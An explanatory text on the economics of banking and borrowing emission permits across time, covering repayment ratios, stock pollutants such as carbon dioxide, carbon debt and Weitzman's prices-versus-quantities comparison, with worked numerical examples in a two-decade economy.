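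Suppose the government issues 30 permits in the first decade and 70 in the second. Free trading then lowers firms' costs by 750 and raises the harm by 250, so their total falls from 4,833 to 4,333.

| Permits issued | Rule | Emissions | Cost of cuts | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | No trading between decades | 50, 50 | 2,083 | 2,083 | 4,167 |
| 50, 50 | Free trading | 60, 40 | 2,000 | 2,333 | 4,333 |
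| 30, 70 | No trading between decades | 30, 70 | 2,750 | 2,083 | 4,833 |
| 30, 70 | Free trading | 60, 40 | 2,000 | 2,333 | 4,333 |
| 30, 70 | Repayment ratio of 1.5 | 46, 46 | 2,430 | 1,763 | 4,193 |

When the total is 100 permits, free trading always leads firms to use 60 in the first decade and 40 in the second, so it misses the best rate by 10 units in each decade. A ban misses it by the number of permits the government has misdated. The ban therefore does better if the first issue is between 40 and 60 permits, and free trading does better outside that range. The government can also issue too many permits in the first decade. If it issues 70 and then 30, the total cost under a ban is again 4,833, but if firms may bank, they save 10 permits for the second decade and the cost falls to 4,333. Whether to allow trading therefore depends on how well the government has dated the permits as well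 as on the kind of harm.

### Why not date the permits correctly?

To set the right repayment ratio, a regulator has to know how marginal harm changes along the best path, and so also the cost of cuts. A regulator who knows this seems to know enough to issue the right number of permits at each date and forbid trading between dates. Hasegawa and Salant quote Paul Leiby and Jonathan Rubin, who extended modified banking to pollutants that accumulate in a 2001 paper, conceding that a regulator may prefer to do this. Akao and Managi (2007), in an earlier version of their paper, call permits that expire after one period "much easier". The regulator needs only the right number of permits for the current period, whereas permit interest requires a forecast of efficient prices and market interest rates over the whole programme.

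Kling and Rubin claim that modified banking should be no harder to run than ordinary banking. This is true of the bookkeeping, since the registry only has to multiply each balance by a number. It is also true of the information needed in their simplest case, where costs and harm stay constant and the ratio depends only on the discount rate. But a flat cap is also right in that case, and if the regulator issues one, firms have no reason to use the ratio. Once costs or harm change, the regulator has to forecast them to set either the ratio or the cap.

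Akao and Managi also tried to have the market set the interest. In their scheme, firms deposit permits in a "permit bank", which keeps each balance in money and pays the ordinary interest rate, so the regulator never has to choose a ratio. In the small economy, a firm that deposits a permit worth 50 has 75 in the second decade and can withdraw 1.5 permits if the price is still 50.

The number of permits a balance buys depends on the later price, which depends on how many permits firms withdraw. Suppose the government issues about 83 permits at the start and none later, which is the right number under this scheme for emissions of 50 units in each decade. Firms could instead emit 55 units in the first decade, at a price of 45, and deposit the remaining permits. By the second decade they would have about 1,910 in the bank. They could use it to buy 26 permits at a price of 74, or 74 permits at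 a price of 26, and at either price they would want to emit that much. The scheme doesn't determine which happens. Akao and Managi concluded in the earlier version that the regulator still has to set the interest rate to be sure of reaching its target.

Firms may trade permits too little if the permits expire quickly. Akao and Managi give the example of a programme for discharges into Wisconsin's Fox River, where firms made only one trade between 1981 and 1986. However, those permits lasted five years and the programme's rules slowed each transfer, so the permits' short life was probably not the main cause.

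If one authority controls the cap and can foresee costs and harm, dating the permits correctly is simpler and the ratio adds nothing. The ratio is more useful when a legislature has already fixed the dates and the regulator can change only the terms of trading, or when costs change in ways the regulator could not foresee. In the last row of the table, the legislature has issued 30 permits for the first decade and 70 for the second, and the regulator sets a ratio of 1.5. Firms borrow 16 permits and repay 24, so they emit 46 units in each decade. The total of 4,193 is only 27 above the first-best, even though the permits are still misdated.

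The repair reduces total emissions from 100 units to 92, because firms repay more permits than they borrow. If the government had instead issued 70 permits in the first decade and 30 in the second, firms would bank 16, get 24 back in the second decade, and emit 54 units in each decade, 108 in all. For smog, the twenty-year total doesn't matter in itself, since only each decade's rate does harm. If the pollutant accumulated, the 8 units above 100 would still be in the air or the soil when the programme ended.

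## Harm from the accumulated stock

One-for-one trading avoids those 8 extra units because it keeps the total at 100 whatever firms do. This does not show that one-for-one trading is right for every pollutant that accumulates, even though the stock adds up the emissions of all dates.

The conclusion is true only of some stock pollutants. If the stock does harm in two successive decades, a unit that firms emit in the first does harm for longer than one they emit in the second. But some of the early unit may disappear before the harm occurs, which makes it less harmful than a late one. *Intertemporal Permit Trading for the Control of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Leiby and Rubin, 2001) combines both effects in one rule for the interest on permits. It covers a pollutant that does both flow harm and stock harm, and then the simpler case of stock harm alone, which Leiby and Rubin thought corresponded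 roughly to the system that the US State Department had proposed for greenhouse gases.

### The shadow cost of the stock

An extra unit of emissions joins the stock and does harm *h* this year. Each year a share γ of what remains disappears, and the rest does harm again. The present value of all this harm is the shadow cost of the stock, *f*. A firm should cut a unit of emissions if doing so costs less than *f* and emit it if the cut costs more, so on the first-best path the permit price equals *f* at every date.

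To find the right permit interest rate, one has to know how fast *f* changes. This year's shadow cost consists of this year's harm plus next year's shadow cost for the part of the unit that remains, discounted by a year:

f(this year) = h + (1 − γ) × f(next year)/(1 + r)

Rearranged, and ignoring terms that are tiny when the rates are small, this becomes

growth rate of f = r + γ − h/f

Future harm counts for more as it gets closer, which makes *f* grow at the discount rate *r*. A unit emitted a year later has had a year less to decay, so more of it remains at any future date, which adds γ to the growth rate. But the later unit does not cause this year's harm, which subtracts *h/f*, that harm's share of the total.

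Akao and Managi's rule, which applies to stock harm as well as flow harm, sets the permit interest rate at the discount rate minus the growth rate of the efficient price. Subtracting the growth rate of *f* from *r* gives Leiby and Rubin's result:

a = h/f − γ

The permit interest rate is *f*, the harm that a unit of stock does now as a share of all the harm it will ever do, minus the decay rate. The discount rate no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects the permit interest rate through *f*.

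If a unit does harm of 1 every year forever and the discount rate is 4%, its shadow cost is 1/0.04, or 25. This year's harm is 4% of that, so permits should earn 4% interest, as they would for smog. If 5% of the stock decays each year, the shadow cost falls to 1/0.09, or about 11. This year's harm is then 9% of the shadow cost, and subtracting the 5% decay leaves 4% again. Decay does not change the interest rate here because it reduces the harm from every unit by the same proportion, regardless of when firms emit it.

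### Three patterns in the small economy

Tarui (2002), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty*, gives a version for two periods that suits the small economy. The repayment ratio is

R = (share that remains) + (1 + r) × h₁/h₂

where h₁ is the harm that an extra unit of stock does in the first decade and h₂ is the harm it does from the second decade on. If a firm emits a unit early, the share that has not decayed is still in the stock in the second decade, and the firm has to make room for it by emitting that much less. The other term makes up for the harm that the unit did in the meantime.

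Suppose first that only the final total does harm, as if the pollutant were filling a reservoir that the public will start to use after twenty years. The pollutant does not decay, and the last of the 100 units does harm of 60 at that point. No harm occurs in the first decade, so the ratio is 1 and the permit interest rate is zero. Firms that trade one for one borrow 10 permits, emit 60 units and then 40, and save 83 without changing the harm. This path is also first-best, because the price in the second decade is 60, equal to the marginal harm, and the price in the first is 40, which is 60 discounted by a decade.

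Suppose that each unit does harm of 16.7 in every decade forever, starting with the decade in which firms emit it. At a discount rate of 50% per decade, the harm from each unit adds up to 50, whether firms emit it early or late, so the efficient price is 50 in both decades and firms should emit 50 units in each. The ratio is 1 + 1.5 × 16.7/50, or 1.5, the same as for smog. Free borrowing moves ten units a decade earlier, which adds ten times 16.7, or 167, to the harm and saves firms 83, so society loses about 83. One-for-one trading is as wrong for this pollutant, which never decays, as for a gas that is gone within a week.

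In the last example, the government wants the stock to be no more than 90 units at the end of the second decade, and a fifth of first-decade emissions disappears before then. If firms emit 50 units in each decade, they just meet this ceiling, with 40 units left from the first decade and 50 from the second. Because only 0.8 of each first-decade unit remains at the end, a firm that borrows one permit should repay 0.8. At that ratio, firms borrow about 16 permits and repay 13. They emit 66 units in the first decade and 37 in the second, the stock ends at 90, and the cost is 1,892.

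| Harm | Efficient emissions | Efficient price | Repayment ratio | Permit interest per year | One-for-one trading, compared with 50 and 50 and no trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the final total | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 1 | 0 | 83 better |
| The same in every decade, for ever | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 1.5 | 4.1% | 83 worse |
| Ceiling on the final stock, a fifth of early emissions decays | 66, 37 | 34, 63 | 0.8 | −2.2% | 83 better, but 108 dearer than the best path |

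Under the ceiling, one-for-one borrowing is safe but wasteful, because the stock ends at 88 units, 2 below the limit. One-for-one banking can push the stock above its target. If the government issues 70 permits and then 30, the stock ends at 86 units without banking and at 88 if firms bank 10 permits. A government that issued those permits to keep the stock at 86 would miss its target even though every firm followed the rules.

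Many pollutants fall between these patterns. Suppose an extra unit of stock does some harm in the first decade, but less than 16.7, the level at which the ratio reaches 1.5. Borrowing ten permits saves firms 83 and adds ten times that harm, so one-for-one trading beats a flat cap without trading as long as the harm per unit is below 8.3, half of 16.7. One-for-one trading is therefore the smaller error when the right interest rate is closer to zero than to the discount rate, at least in an economy this simple with flat caps.

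Leiby and Rubin's more general system covers pollutants like sulphur dioxide, which harm people on the day of emission and soils for decades. The efficient price is the flow harm plus the shadow cost of the stock. Suppose each unit causes harm of 20 on release and 45 at the end of the second decade. The later harm, discounted by a factor of 1.5, is 30 in the first decade, so the efficient price is 20 + 30 = 50 in the first decade and 20 + 45 = 65 in the second. The ratio is 1.5 × 50/65, or 1.15.

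### Which pattern fits carbon dioxide

Economists long treated carbon dioxide as a pollutant whose stock must stay below a ceiling. If the gas decays, a tonne emitted early uses up less room under that ceiling than one emitted late, and the cheapest way to meet the target is a carbon price that rises at the interest rate plus the decay rate. In 2017, Derek Lemoine and Ivan Rudik argued that warming lags emissions by decades, so governments could delay cuts even longer and keep carbon prices very low at first.

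Dietz and Venmans (2018), in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, reject both the long lag before carbon dioxide warms the air and the later decay of that warming. In climate models, a pulse of carbon dioxide reaches its full warming effect within five to ten years, and the warming then stays roughly constant. The concentration of the gas falls as oceans and plants absorb it, but the oceans also take up heat slowly, so some warming is delayed, which offsets the effect of the falling concentration. Mixing of surface and deep water governs how fast the oceans absorb both heat and carbon. In DICE, by contrast, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy, warming from a pulse takes about 40 years to peak.

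The pulse also causes about the same warming however much carbon dioxide is already in the air. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps less heat, but the oceans absorb a smaller share of new emissions, and the two changes roughly cancel. Warming is therefore nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. In the stock equation, the stock that matters for harm is cumulative emissions, and its decay rate is about zero, even though the gas itself leaves the air.

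Dietz and Venmans list the limits of this approximation. Almost all models show slightly less warming per tonne once cumulative emissions pass about 7,700 billion tonnes. Some models show warming or cooling after emissions stop. The relation holds only for carbon dioxide, so methane, with its twelve-year life, has to be modelled separately.

A stock that doesn't decay can cause harm that depends on its final total or harm that recurs every year. Carbon dioxide fits the second case, because a warmer world loses crops and suffers coastal floods every year, not only in the year when warming peaks. In Dietz and Venmans's model, the yearly harm from a tonne grows with the economy, because damage is a share of world output. Damage also rises with the square of warming (2% of output at 2°C and 8% at 4°C), so each tonne does more harm in a hotter world. Both effects shift a tonne's harm toward the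 future, which lowers *h/f* and therefore the permit interest rate.

Their central values give the rate. At 1°C of warming, an extra billion tonnes costs about 0.0005% of world output this year. On the optimal path, the price of a billion tonnes, which equals its shadow cost, starts at about 0.06% of world output. This year's harm is therefore about 0.8% of the shadow cost, and with no decay to subtract, a permit should earn about 0.8% a year. A firm that borrowed one permit for ten years would repay about 1.08. Australia's surcharge of 10% a year is far higher than the accumulation of carbon dioxide can justify, so it needs another justification, such as keeping borrowing rare.

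Carbon dioxide thus does harm year after year, but the appropriate interest rate for its permits is close to that for a pollutant whose final total is all that matters. *Cumulative Carbon Emissions and Climate Change* argues that current emissions deserve a much heavier weight than future ones because carbon dioxide is cumulative and irreversible. Permanence alone doesn't imply this, since a permanent tonne would be equally bad at any date if only the final total did harm. The extra weight comes from the harm that the early tonne does before the late one arrives, and at 0.8% a year, that harm makes a tonne only about 8% worse if it is emitted ten years sooner.

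Over a century, however, even a low rate changes the path considerably. Dietz and Venmans compare two planners who meet the same limit on warming. The first minimizes only the cost of abatement, and the resulting carbon price follows the simple Hotelling rule, as it would in a market with one-for-one trading and a fixed total. The second also counts the harm along the way, and emissions start 31% lower. One-for-one trading in carbon permits is a small error over a phase of five or ten years but a serious one if firms can borrow over several decades.

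A limit on warming also adds a second part to the carbon price. *The Safe Carbon Budget* splits the price into a damage part, which rises gradually, and a Hotelling part, which rises at the interest rate and reflects the scarcity of emissions allowed under the limit. Dietz and Venmans split the price the same way. With their central values and a 2°C limit, the permit interest rate again starts at about 0.8%, because the Hotelling part is small at first.

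Some climate targets leave out harm done before the target date. Coppens and Venmans (2023), in *The welfare properties of climate targets*, distinguish between temperature limits that apply immediately and limits that apply only from 2100, which allow the temperature to overshoot until then. A limit that applies only from 2100 treats carbon dioxide as if only the final total did harm. Zero interest on permits is right for a government that holds this view, but whether a government should hold it remains open.

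### Interest on carbon debt

If warming depends on cumulative emissions, a limit on warming is also a limit on the total that people may still emit, which climate scientists call the remaining carbon budget. For this reason, Millar, Allen and colleagues (2016) argued in *The cumulative carbon budget and its implications* for recasting long-term climate policy as a stock problem. Many scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C borrow emissions by exceeding the budget and then removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. In a middle-of-the-road scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the excess equals about nine years of global emissions at the pre-pandemic level.

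Bednar, Obersteiner and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the net negative carbon economy*, call this sum "carbon debt" and point out that no carbon market makes anyone responsible for repaying it. They propose that each emitter that exceeds the budget take on a Carbon Removal Obligation, a duty to remove the same number of tonnes later, and pay interest until it does. A central bank would set a base rate and issue the debt to commercial banks. The banks would pass it on to emitters, charge risky borrowers more, and remain liable if a borrower failed.

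Firms pay this interest in money, unlike Kling and Rubin's, and still repay one tonne for each tonne borrowed. When the government in the small economy issues 30 permits and then 70, a repayment ratio of 1.5 lowers total emissions to 92 units. If firms instead repay one permit for each one borrowed and pay 50% interest in cash on its value, they borrow 20 and emit 50 units in each decade, so the total stays at 100. For each permit borrowed, a firm hands in one permit worth 50 in the second decade and pays 25 in interest. Cash interest can therefore change the timing of emissions without changing their total, so it suits a stock pollutant with a fixed carbon budget better than a repayment ratio above one does.

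Bednar and colleagues prove that firms no longer gain from discounting when the interest rate on carbon debt equals the market rate, as happens in the small economy. They test constant interest rates from 0 to 8% on 13 sets of assumptions that lead to 2°C. At 8%, the median path incurs no debt. In more than three quarters of the scenarios with a rate above 2%, the discounted cost rises by less than 12.5%.

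The results for 1.5°C are less clear. Bednar and colleagues add direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air, which gives 78 sets of assumptions, and focus on the 26 in which interest cuts the debt by at least 30%. In these, the median debt falls from about 11 years of global emissions to about 7, and discounted abatement costs rise from 1.6% to 2.0% of world output. But large-scale air capture is available in 81% of the 26 sets, compared with half of all 78. If air capture proves scarce or expensive, either interest on the debt will make firms cut more at a much higher cost, or the 1.5°C target will be impossible to meet. In the model, the cost of air capture stays constant while other technologies become cheaper on a fixed schedule, so firms gain by waiting to use them. Bednar and colleagues expect earlier cuts to lower costs sooner than this schedule allows.

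They charge interest mainly to cover risk. A debtor may go bankrupt, removal may prove harder than the scenarios assume, and a temporary overshoot may thaw permafrost and release more carbon. They do not calculate the best rate. Leiby and Rubin's rule, with Dietz and Venmans's values, puts the ordinary harm from emitting early at about 0.8% a year. Most of a rate as high as 8% would therefore have to come from the chance that debtors don't repay or from permanent damage caused by a temporary overshoot. In *Beyond emissions trading to a negative carbon economy*, Bednar, Macinante and colleagues have since revised the proposal and worked on how governments could implement it.

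### When firms discount more than the public

So far firms and the government have used the same discount rate. If firms' rate is higher, they borrow more than the public would want, even when the date of a tonne makes no difference to the harm. Leiby and Rubin correct for this by adding the difference between the two rates to the permit interest:

a = h/f − γ + (private rate − social rate)

The government calculates *f* with its own rate, because *f* measures harm to the public. The extra term cancels the additional gain that firms see in waiting.

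Suppose that in the small economy only the final total does harm, firms discount at 50% per decade, and the government discounts at 20% per decade, or about 1.8% a year. The government would like the price to rise by 20% between the decades, from 45.5 to 54.5. Under one-for-one trading it rises by 50%, from 40 to 60. At the government's discount rate, the cuts cost 2,300 under one-for-one trading, slightly more than the 2,292 they cost without borrowing, when firms cut 50 units in each decade. The best path costs 2,273. A repayment ratio of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, leads to the prices the government wants, provided the government also issues the right number of permits.

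For carbon dioxide, this correction can be larger than the interest rate based on harm alone. If firms discount at three percentage points more than the government does, the permit interest rate rises from 0.8% to 3.8%, and a firm that borrows for ten years repays 1.45 permits instead of 1.08 for each permit borrowed. Quemin and Trotignon's two estimates of European firms' discount rates, about 3% and about 7%, differ by four points, so the uncertainty in the correction is larger than the three-point correction in this example.

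Economists may also disagree about whether to make the correction at all. Cutting emissions uses money that firms could have invested elsewhere. If those investments would have earned the private rate, the public loses that return too, so the higher private rate is the right one for discounting the cost of cuts. The case for the correction is stronger where firms' rate is high for reasons that don't reflect a cost to society, such as managers looking only a few years ahead.

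### Repairing negotiated caps

Leiby and Rubin also consider a suboptimal path of caps negotiated by governments. They adjust the repayment ratio for how firms will respond, and conclude that this could lower the net cost to society. They use a simple numerical simulation to illustrate the potential gains from various banking rules.

A regulator with full knowledge who can choose any ratio can always match the better of one-for-one trading and a ban. Setting the ratio to 1 gives one-for-one trading, and setting it so that firms have no reason to move permits between periods gives the same result as a ban. The size of the improvement depends on how badly the negotiated caps are timed, as it did in the small economy when the legislature issued 30 permits and then 70.

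### What the regulator has to know

Leiby and Rubin's regulator sets both the repayment ratio and the total number of permits. When the ratio is not 1, the total has to be a weighted sum in which each second-decade permit counts as 1/*R* of a first-decade one. Otherwise, firms that move permits between decades change the stock in ways the regulator didn't plan, like the 8 extra units at the end of the two-decade smog example.

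To set the total, the regulator needs the shadow cost of the stock in money, which depends on all future harm from a unit emitted today. That harm depends on how large the stock will be, and therefore on future emissions, the cost of cutting them and economic growth. Dietz and Venmans show how uncertain the result is for carbon dioxide. The warming per tonne may be 50% higher or lower than their central value, and the damage from a given amount of warming may be half or twice as large. Their optimal peak warming is 3.4°C, but it changes in proportion to several of these parameters, and they find many plausible combinations in which 2°C or less is best.

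The ratio requires less, because it depends on *h/f*. If harm is twice as large as the regulator thought at every date, *h* and *f* both double, and *h/f* stays the same as long as emissions don't change. Emissions would change on a new optimal path, but the effect on *h/f* is modest. Raising the damage coefficient in Dietz and Venmans's model from half its central value to twice that value multiplies the starting price of carbon by about 2.6, but raises the permit interest rate only from about 0.7% to 1.0%.

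The rate is much more sensitive to discounting. With the highest value that Dietz and Venmans consider for how much people prefer the present to the future, the rate rises to about 2.7% a year, because the distant harm that makes *f* large counts for less. A regulator who can't measure climate damage well could still set a reasonable interest rate on permits, but would have to take a position on the discount rate, which is partly an ethical question.

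The decay rate can also be uncertain. In the example with the ceiling, firms that repay 0.8 permits for each one borrowed emit 66 units and then 37. If nothing decays, the stock ends at 103 units instead of 90. If permits expire at the end of each decade, a regulator who learns this after the first decade can still meet the ceiling by issuing 24 permits for the second decade instead of 37. The regulator cannot make this change after promising firms a fixed total at the start.

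Tarui proves in general that if the regulator commits to a total before learning how fast the stock decays, banking and borrowing can do no better on average than permits that expire, and will usually do worse. If the regulator can change firms' permits once the decay is known, banking and borrowing can again reach the efficient outcome, but firms that use them have to plan without knowing how many permits they will have or what each will be worth.

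## Uncertain costs

Governments are often unsure how much it will cost to cut emissions. A cold winter or a jump in the price of gas can make cuts more expensive than expected, and firms usually find out before the government does. Banking and borrowing look especially useful in these cases, because firms can cut less while costs are high and more once they fall.

A government that is unsure about costs can also tax each unit of emissions instead of issuing permits. The tax fixes the price and lets firms choose the quantity. With full information, the two policies have the same result. In the small economy, 50 permits in a decade lead to a price of 50, and a tax of 50 leads firms to emit 50 units. The results differ when firms know something about their costs that the government does not.

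### A fixed price or a fixed quantity

Martin Weitzman worked out the difference in a 1974 article, *Prices vs. Quantities*. Suppose cutting a unit in the small economy is equally likely to cost 10 more or 10 less than the government expected. Economists call this surprise a cost shock and write it θ (theta). Firms see the shock before they decide how much to cut, but the government has to choose its policy before seeing it. Weitzman leaves out discounting, as do the examples here unless noted, so firms move cuts between decades only when costs differ.

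The comparison depends on two slopes, *c* and *b*. Marginal cost rises by *c* with each further unit that firms cut, and *c* is 1 in the small economy. The marginal benefit of cutting falls by *b* with each further unit cut. Since the benefit of a cut is the harm it prevents, marginal harm also rises by *b* with each further unit emitted. Marginal harm is 50 when firms emit 50 units, as it was for smog, but *b* can now take any value.

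If costs are 10 higher than expected and the government has issued 50 permits, firms cut 50 units, and the last cut costs 60 but prevents only 50 of harm. Under a tax of 50, they stop at 40 units. The ten cuts they avoid would have cost between 50 and 60 each, so they save 550. If *b* is 0.5, those ten units do between 50 and 55 of harm each, or 525 in all, and the tax does better than the permits by 25. If *b* is 1.5, the harm is 575, and the tax does worse by 25. When costs are 10 lower than expected, firms that pay the tax cut 60 units instead of 50, and the tax again does better by 25 if *b* is 0.5 and worse by 25 if *b* is 1.5.

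Weitzman's general formula for the average advantage of a fixed price over a fixed quantity in one period is

E[θ²] × (c − b)/(2c²)

where E[ ] means the average over all possible shocks. A fixed price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal harm, and a fixed quantity is better if marginal harm is steeper.

Neither policy gives the right response to the shock. With full information, the government would want firms to cut 10/(1 + *b*) fewer units when costs are 10 higher, which is 6.7 fewer if *b* is 0.5 and 4 fewer if *b* is 1.5. Firms don't change their cuts at all under a fixed quantity, and they cut 10 fewer units under a tax. The tax is therefore closer to the right response when *b* is below 1. When *b* is 1, as with the smog in the small economy, where marginal harm and marginal cost are equally steep, the right response is 5 units and the policies are equally good because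 each misses it by 5.

Uncertainty about harm does not change the comparison between the two policies as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. Under either policy, firms respond to their own costs and not to news about harm, so both policies are equally wrong when estimates of harm change.

### Why banking falls in between

In a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2020, Weitzman extended the comparison to two periods and added banking and borrowing. Costs in the two periods have separate shocks, θ₁ and θ₂. Firms know both from the start, while the regulator knows only how likely each shock is. The table shows how many units firms cut in each decade of the small economy if the shocks are independent.

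| Cost shock, first and second decade | Fixed quantities | Banking and borrowing | Tax of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, +10 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| +10, −10 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| −10, +10 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| −10, −10 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 60, 60 |

When firms respond to a shock by cutting 40 or 60 units in a decade instead of 50, society gains 25 if *b* is 0.5 and loses 25 if *b* is 1.5. Under the tax, firms do this in both decades whatever the shocks, so society gains or loses 50 in total. Under banking and borrowing, they do it only when the two decades' shocks differ, which is half the time, so the average total gain or loss is 25.

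Weitzman's formulas give the same numbers. Compared with fixed quantities, banking and borrowing gain

E[(θ₂ − θ₁)²] × (c − b)/(4c²)

and a fixed price gains

(E[θ₁²] + E[θ₂²]) × (c − b)/(2c²)

In the example, the squared difference between the shocks is 400 half the time and zero otherwise, so its average is 200. The average square of each shock is 100.

Both formulas contain *c* − *b*, so banking is better than fixed quantities exactly when a tax is. Any pair of shocks has a part that differs between the decades and a part that is common to both. Firms that bank and borrow respond only to the difference, because their total cut has to stay at 100, while firms that pay a tax respond to both parts. The tax therefore gains or loses more, and banking and borrowing fall between the other two policies, whatever the slopes and however the shocks are distributed. Banking gives the same result as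 fixed quantities if the shocks are always equal, and the same result as the tax if they are always opposite.

Banking can do worse than fixed quantities, although economists tend to expect it to do better every time because it meets the same total at a lower cost. When firms even out their costs, they make the harm uneven. Suppose *b* is 1.5 and costs are high in the first decade and low in the second. With fixed quantities, marginal cost is 60 and then 40, while marginal harm is 50 in both decades. With banking and borrowing, marginal cost is 50 in both decades, but firms emit 60 units and then 40, so marginal harm is 65 and then 35. Society loses more from the uneven harm than it saves on emission cuts.

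Weitzman chose assumptions that favour banking, such as firms that know their costs two periods ahead, and still found that the better of a fixed price and a fixed quantity always outperformed it. He saw a use for banking if politics rules out the better fixed policy, since banking is then the next best, or if the regulator cannot tell which slope is steeper, since banking avoids the worst outcome.

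Banking falls exactly halfway between a price and permits without banking only because there are two periods. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams, 2002) had already derived similar formulas for any number of periods with independent shocks. By those formulas, when harm comes from the current rate and firms can trade freely over *N* periods, banking has (*N* − 1)/*N* of a price's gain or loss relative to permits without banking, which is 90% over ten periods.

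The ranking also covers only the three pure policies, and Williams and Weitzman note that combinations can do better. In the small economy with *b* = 0.5, the government could issue 50 permits in each decade, offer to sell more at 53.3 and offer to buy them back at 46.7. Firms would then cut 43.3 units when costs are high and 56.7 when they are low, the right response to each shock. The gain over fixed quantities would be 67, compared with 50 for the tax. With more than two possible shocks, a single pair of prices could not be right every time. Besides its borrowing provisions, the Waxman-Markey bill included a price floor and a price ceiling with a limited number of extra permits.

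### When only the total does harm

So far, each decade's emissions have caused separate harm. Suppose instead that harm depends only on the total over both decades, as with the reservoir that the public starts to use after twenty years. Firms that bank and borrow emit the same total as under fixed quantities, so the harm is the same and only the costs differ.

The saving can be worked out directly. Under fixed quantities, firms cut 50 units in each decade. If they instead cut *x* units fewer in the first decade, they save (50 + θ₁)*x* − *cx*²/2. Cutting *x* more in the second costs them (50 + θ₂)*x* + *cx*²/2. Their net saving is

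(θ₁ − θ₂)x − cx²

This is largest when *x* is (θ₁ − θ₂)/(2*c*), and it then equals (θ₁ − θ₂)²/(4*c*). On average, banking and borrowing therefore beat fixed quantities by

E[(θ₂ − θ₁)²]/(4c)

In the example this is 200/4, or 50. It does not depend on the slope of marginal harm, so banking and borrowing are better than fixed quantities no matter how steeply harm rises with the total.

A tax lets the total vary. When costs are high in both decades, firms cut 80 units instead of 100, and the extra 20 units may do a lot of harm. The table gives the average gain over fixed quantities if the shocks are independent. Here *b* now stands for the rise in marginal harm with each further unit of the total.

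| *b* | Banking and borrowing | Tax of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 50 | −50 |

Banking does better than the tax when *b* is above 0.5. The threshold is half of *c* because firms can spread an extra unit of the total cut over two decades, so the marginal cost of the total rises half as fast as the marginal cost in one decade. Weitzman gives a full ranking for this case in a footnote, but the tax's place in it depends on whether *b* refers to one period's emissions or to the total, and on how the shocks are related. The tax does better than fixed quantities when *b* is below 1 if the shocks are independent, but only when *b* is below 0.5 if they are identical.

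### Cuts that can replace each other

Williams treats cuts at different dates as different goods, which are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable. Cleaner air this July does not make clean air next July less valuable, so cuts in a flow pollutant such as smog are not substitutes over time. The reservoir is at the other extreme, where only the total does harm and a cut in one decade completely replaces a cut in another.

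Williams measures this with a number φ (phi). It is the effect of one period's emissions on another period's marginal harm, as a share of their effect on their own period's marginal harm. For smog φ is 0 and for the reservoir it is 1. With independent shocks, banking and borrowing beat fixed quantities if

c > b(1 − φ)

With two periods, bankable permits also beat a fixed price if *c* is less than *b*(1 + φ). If φ is 0, the two conditions cannot both hold, so banking is never the best of the three, which agrees with Weitzman's later result. If φ is above 0, banking is best for a range of slopes that widens as φ rises. In the small economy with *b* = 1.5, banking loses 25 if φ is 0, breaks even if φ is a third, and gains 35 if φ is 0.8.

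Williams concludes that governments should generally allow banking for stock pollutants and forbid it for flow pollutants. The same principle applies to trade between places. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a firm emits it, so firms should be free to trade permits across borders. A pollutant that harms only its own neighbourhood is poorly suited to such trade. RECLAIM, a smog programme in Los Angeles, let firms sell permits from the coast to inland areas but not the other way.

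A repayment ratio does not remove the problem for flow pollutants. Suppose firms and the government again discount the second decade at 50%, the pollutant is smog, and the repayment ratio is 1.5, as Kling and Rubin recommend. If costs turn out 10 higher in the first decade and 10 lower in the second, firms borrow 8 permits and repay 12, because that makes their marginal cost 52 in both decades. The ratio removes only the borrowing caused by discounting. Whether firms' response to the shocks helps society still depends on the slopes of marginal cost and marginal harm. A regulator can set the ratio according to the harm it expects at each date, but if marginal harm changes with emissions, the right ratio changes as soon as firms respond to unforeseen costs.

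For real stock pollutants, an early cut and a later cut are partial substitutes, because only the early cut prevents the harm done between the two dates. They are close substitutes if the stock decays slowly and people discount the future little, since most of the harm then comes after both dates. Methane decays at about 8% a year, so cuts one year apart are close substitutes, but cuts thirty years apart are poor ones, because only about 9% of a tonne emitted at the earlier date is left at the later one.

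Williams argues that the American sulphur dioxide programme allows banking when it should not. This is right for the harm to people's lungs, but for the acid in soils and lakes, cuts made a few years apart can substitute for each other. Whether the programme should allow banking therefore depends on how much of the damage comes from each kind of harm.

A cut made now can also change the cost of later cuts. If a firm that installs a filter this year can cut more cheaply for the next twenty years, a larger cut now is a reason to make larger cuts later as well. Banking instead lets the firm cut less later if it cuts more now. Williams points out that such adjustment costs therefore weaken the case for banking, although its supporters sometimes cite them in its favour.

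The carbon dioxide emitted in one regulatory period of five or ten years is a tiny part of the stock that does the harm, so marginal harm hardly changes with that period's emissions and *b* is close to zero. In Weitzman's theory, a fixed price is then best, banking second and fixed quantities last. He recommends a carbon tax, and advises governments that insist on a cap to allow banking and borrowing.

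Many governments insist on a cap. *Managing Permit Markets to Stabilize Prices* (Newell, Pizer and Zhang, 2003) attributes the American preference for permits to the politics of taxes. A tax moves money from firms to the government and makes the policy's cost visible, while free permits give existing firms something valuable and let politicians decide who gets it. A tax also involves legislative committees and agencies that do not normally deal with the environment.

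### Firms that can't see ahead or borrow

In Weitzman's model, firms know their costs two periods ahead and can borrow without limit. Hardly any real firm can do either. Suppose firms in the small economy know only the current shock. If costs are 10 higher in the first decade, they expect ordinary costs in the second, so they cut 45 units now and leave 55 for later, a change of 5 units instead of 10. If costs turn out to be high in the second decade too, firms would have done better not to wait. If firms also cannot borrow, they can respond only when costs are low in the first decade, by banking 5 permits. The table gives the average gain over fixed quantities when the government issues 50 permits in each decade.

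| What firms know and may do | Separate harm each decade, *b* = 0.5 | Separate harm each decade, *b* = 1.5 | Harm only from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know both shocks, bank and borrow | 25 | −25 | 50 |
| Know only the current shock, bank and borrow | 12.5 | −12.5 | 25 |
| Know only the current shock, bank but not borrow | 6.25 | −6.25 | 12.5 |

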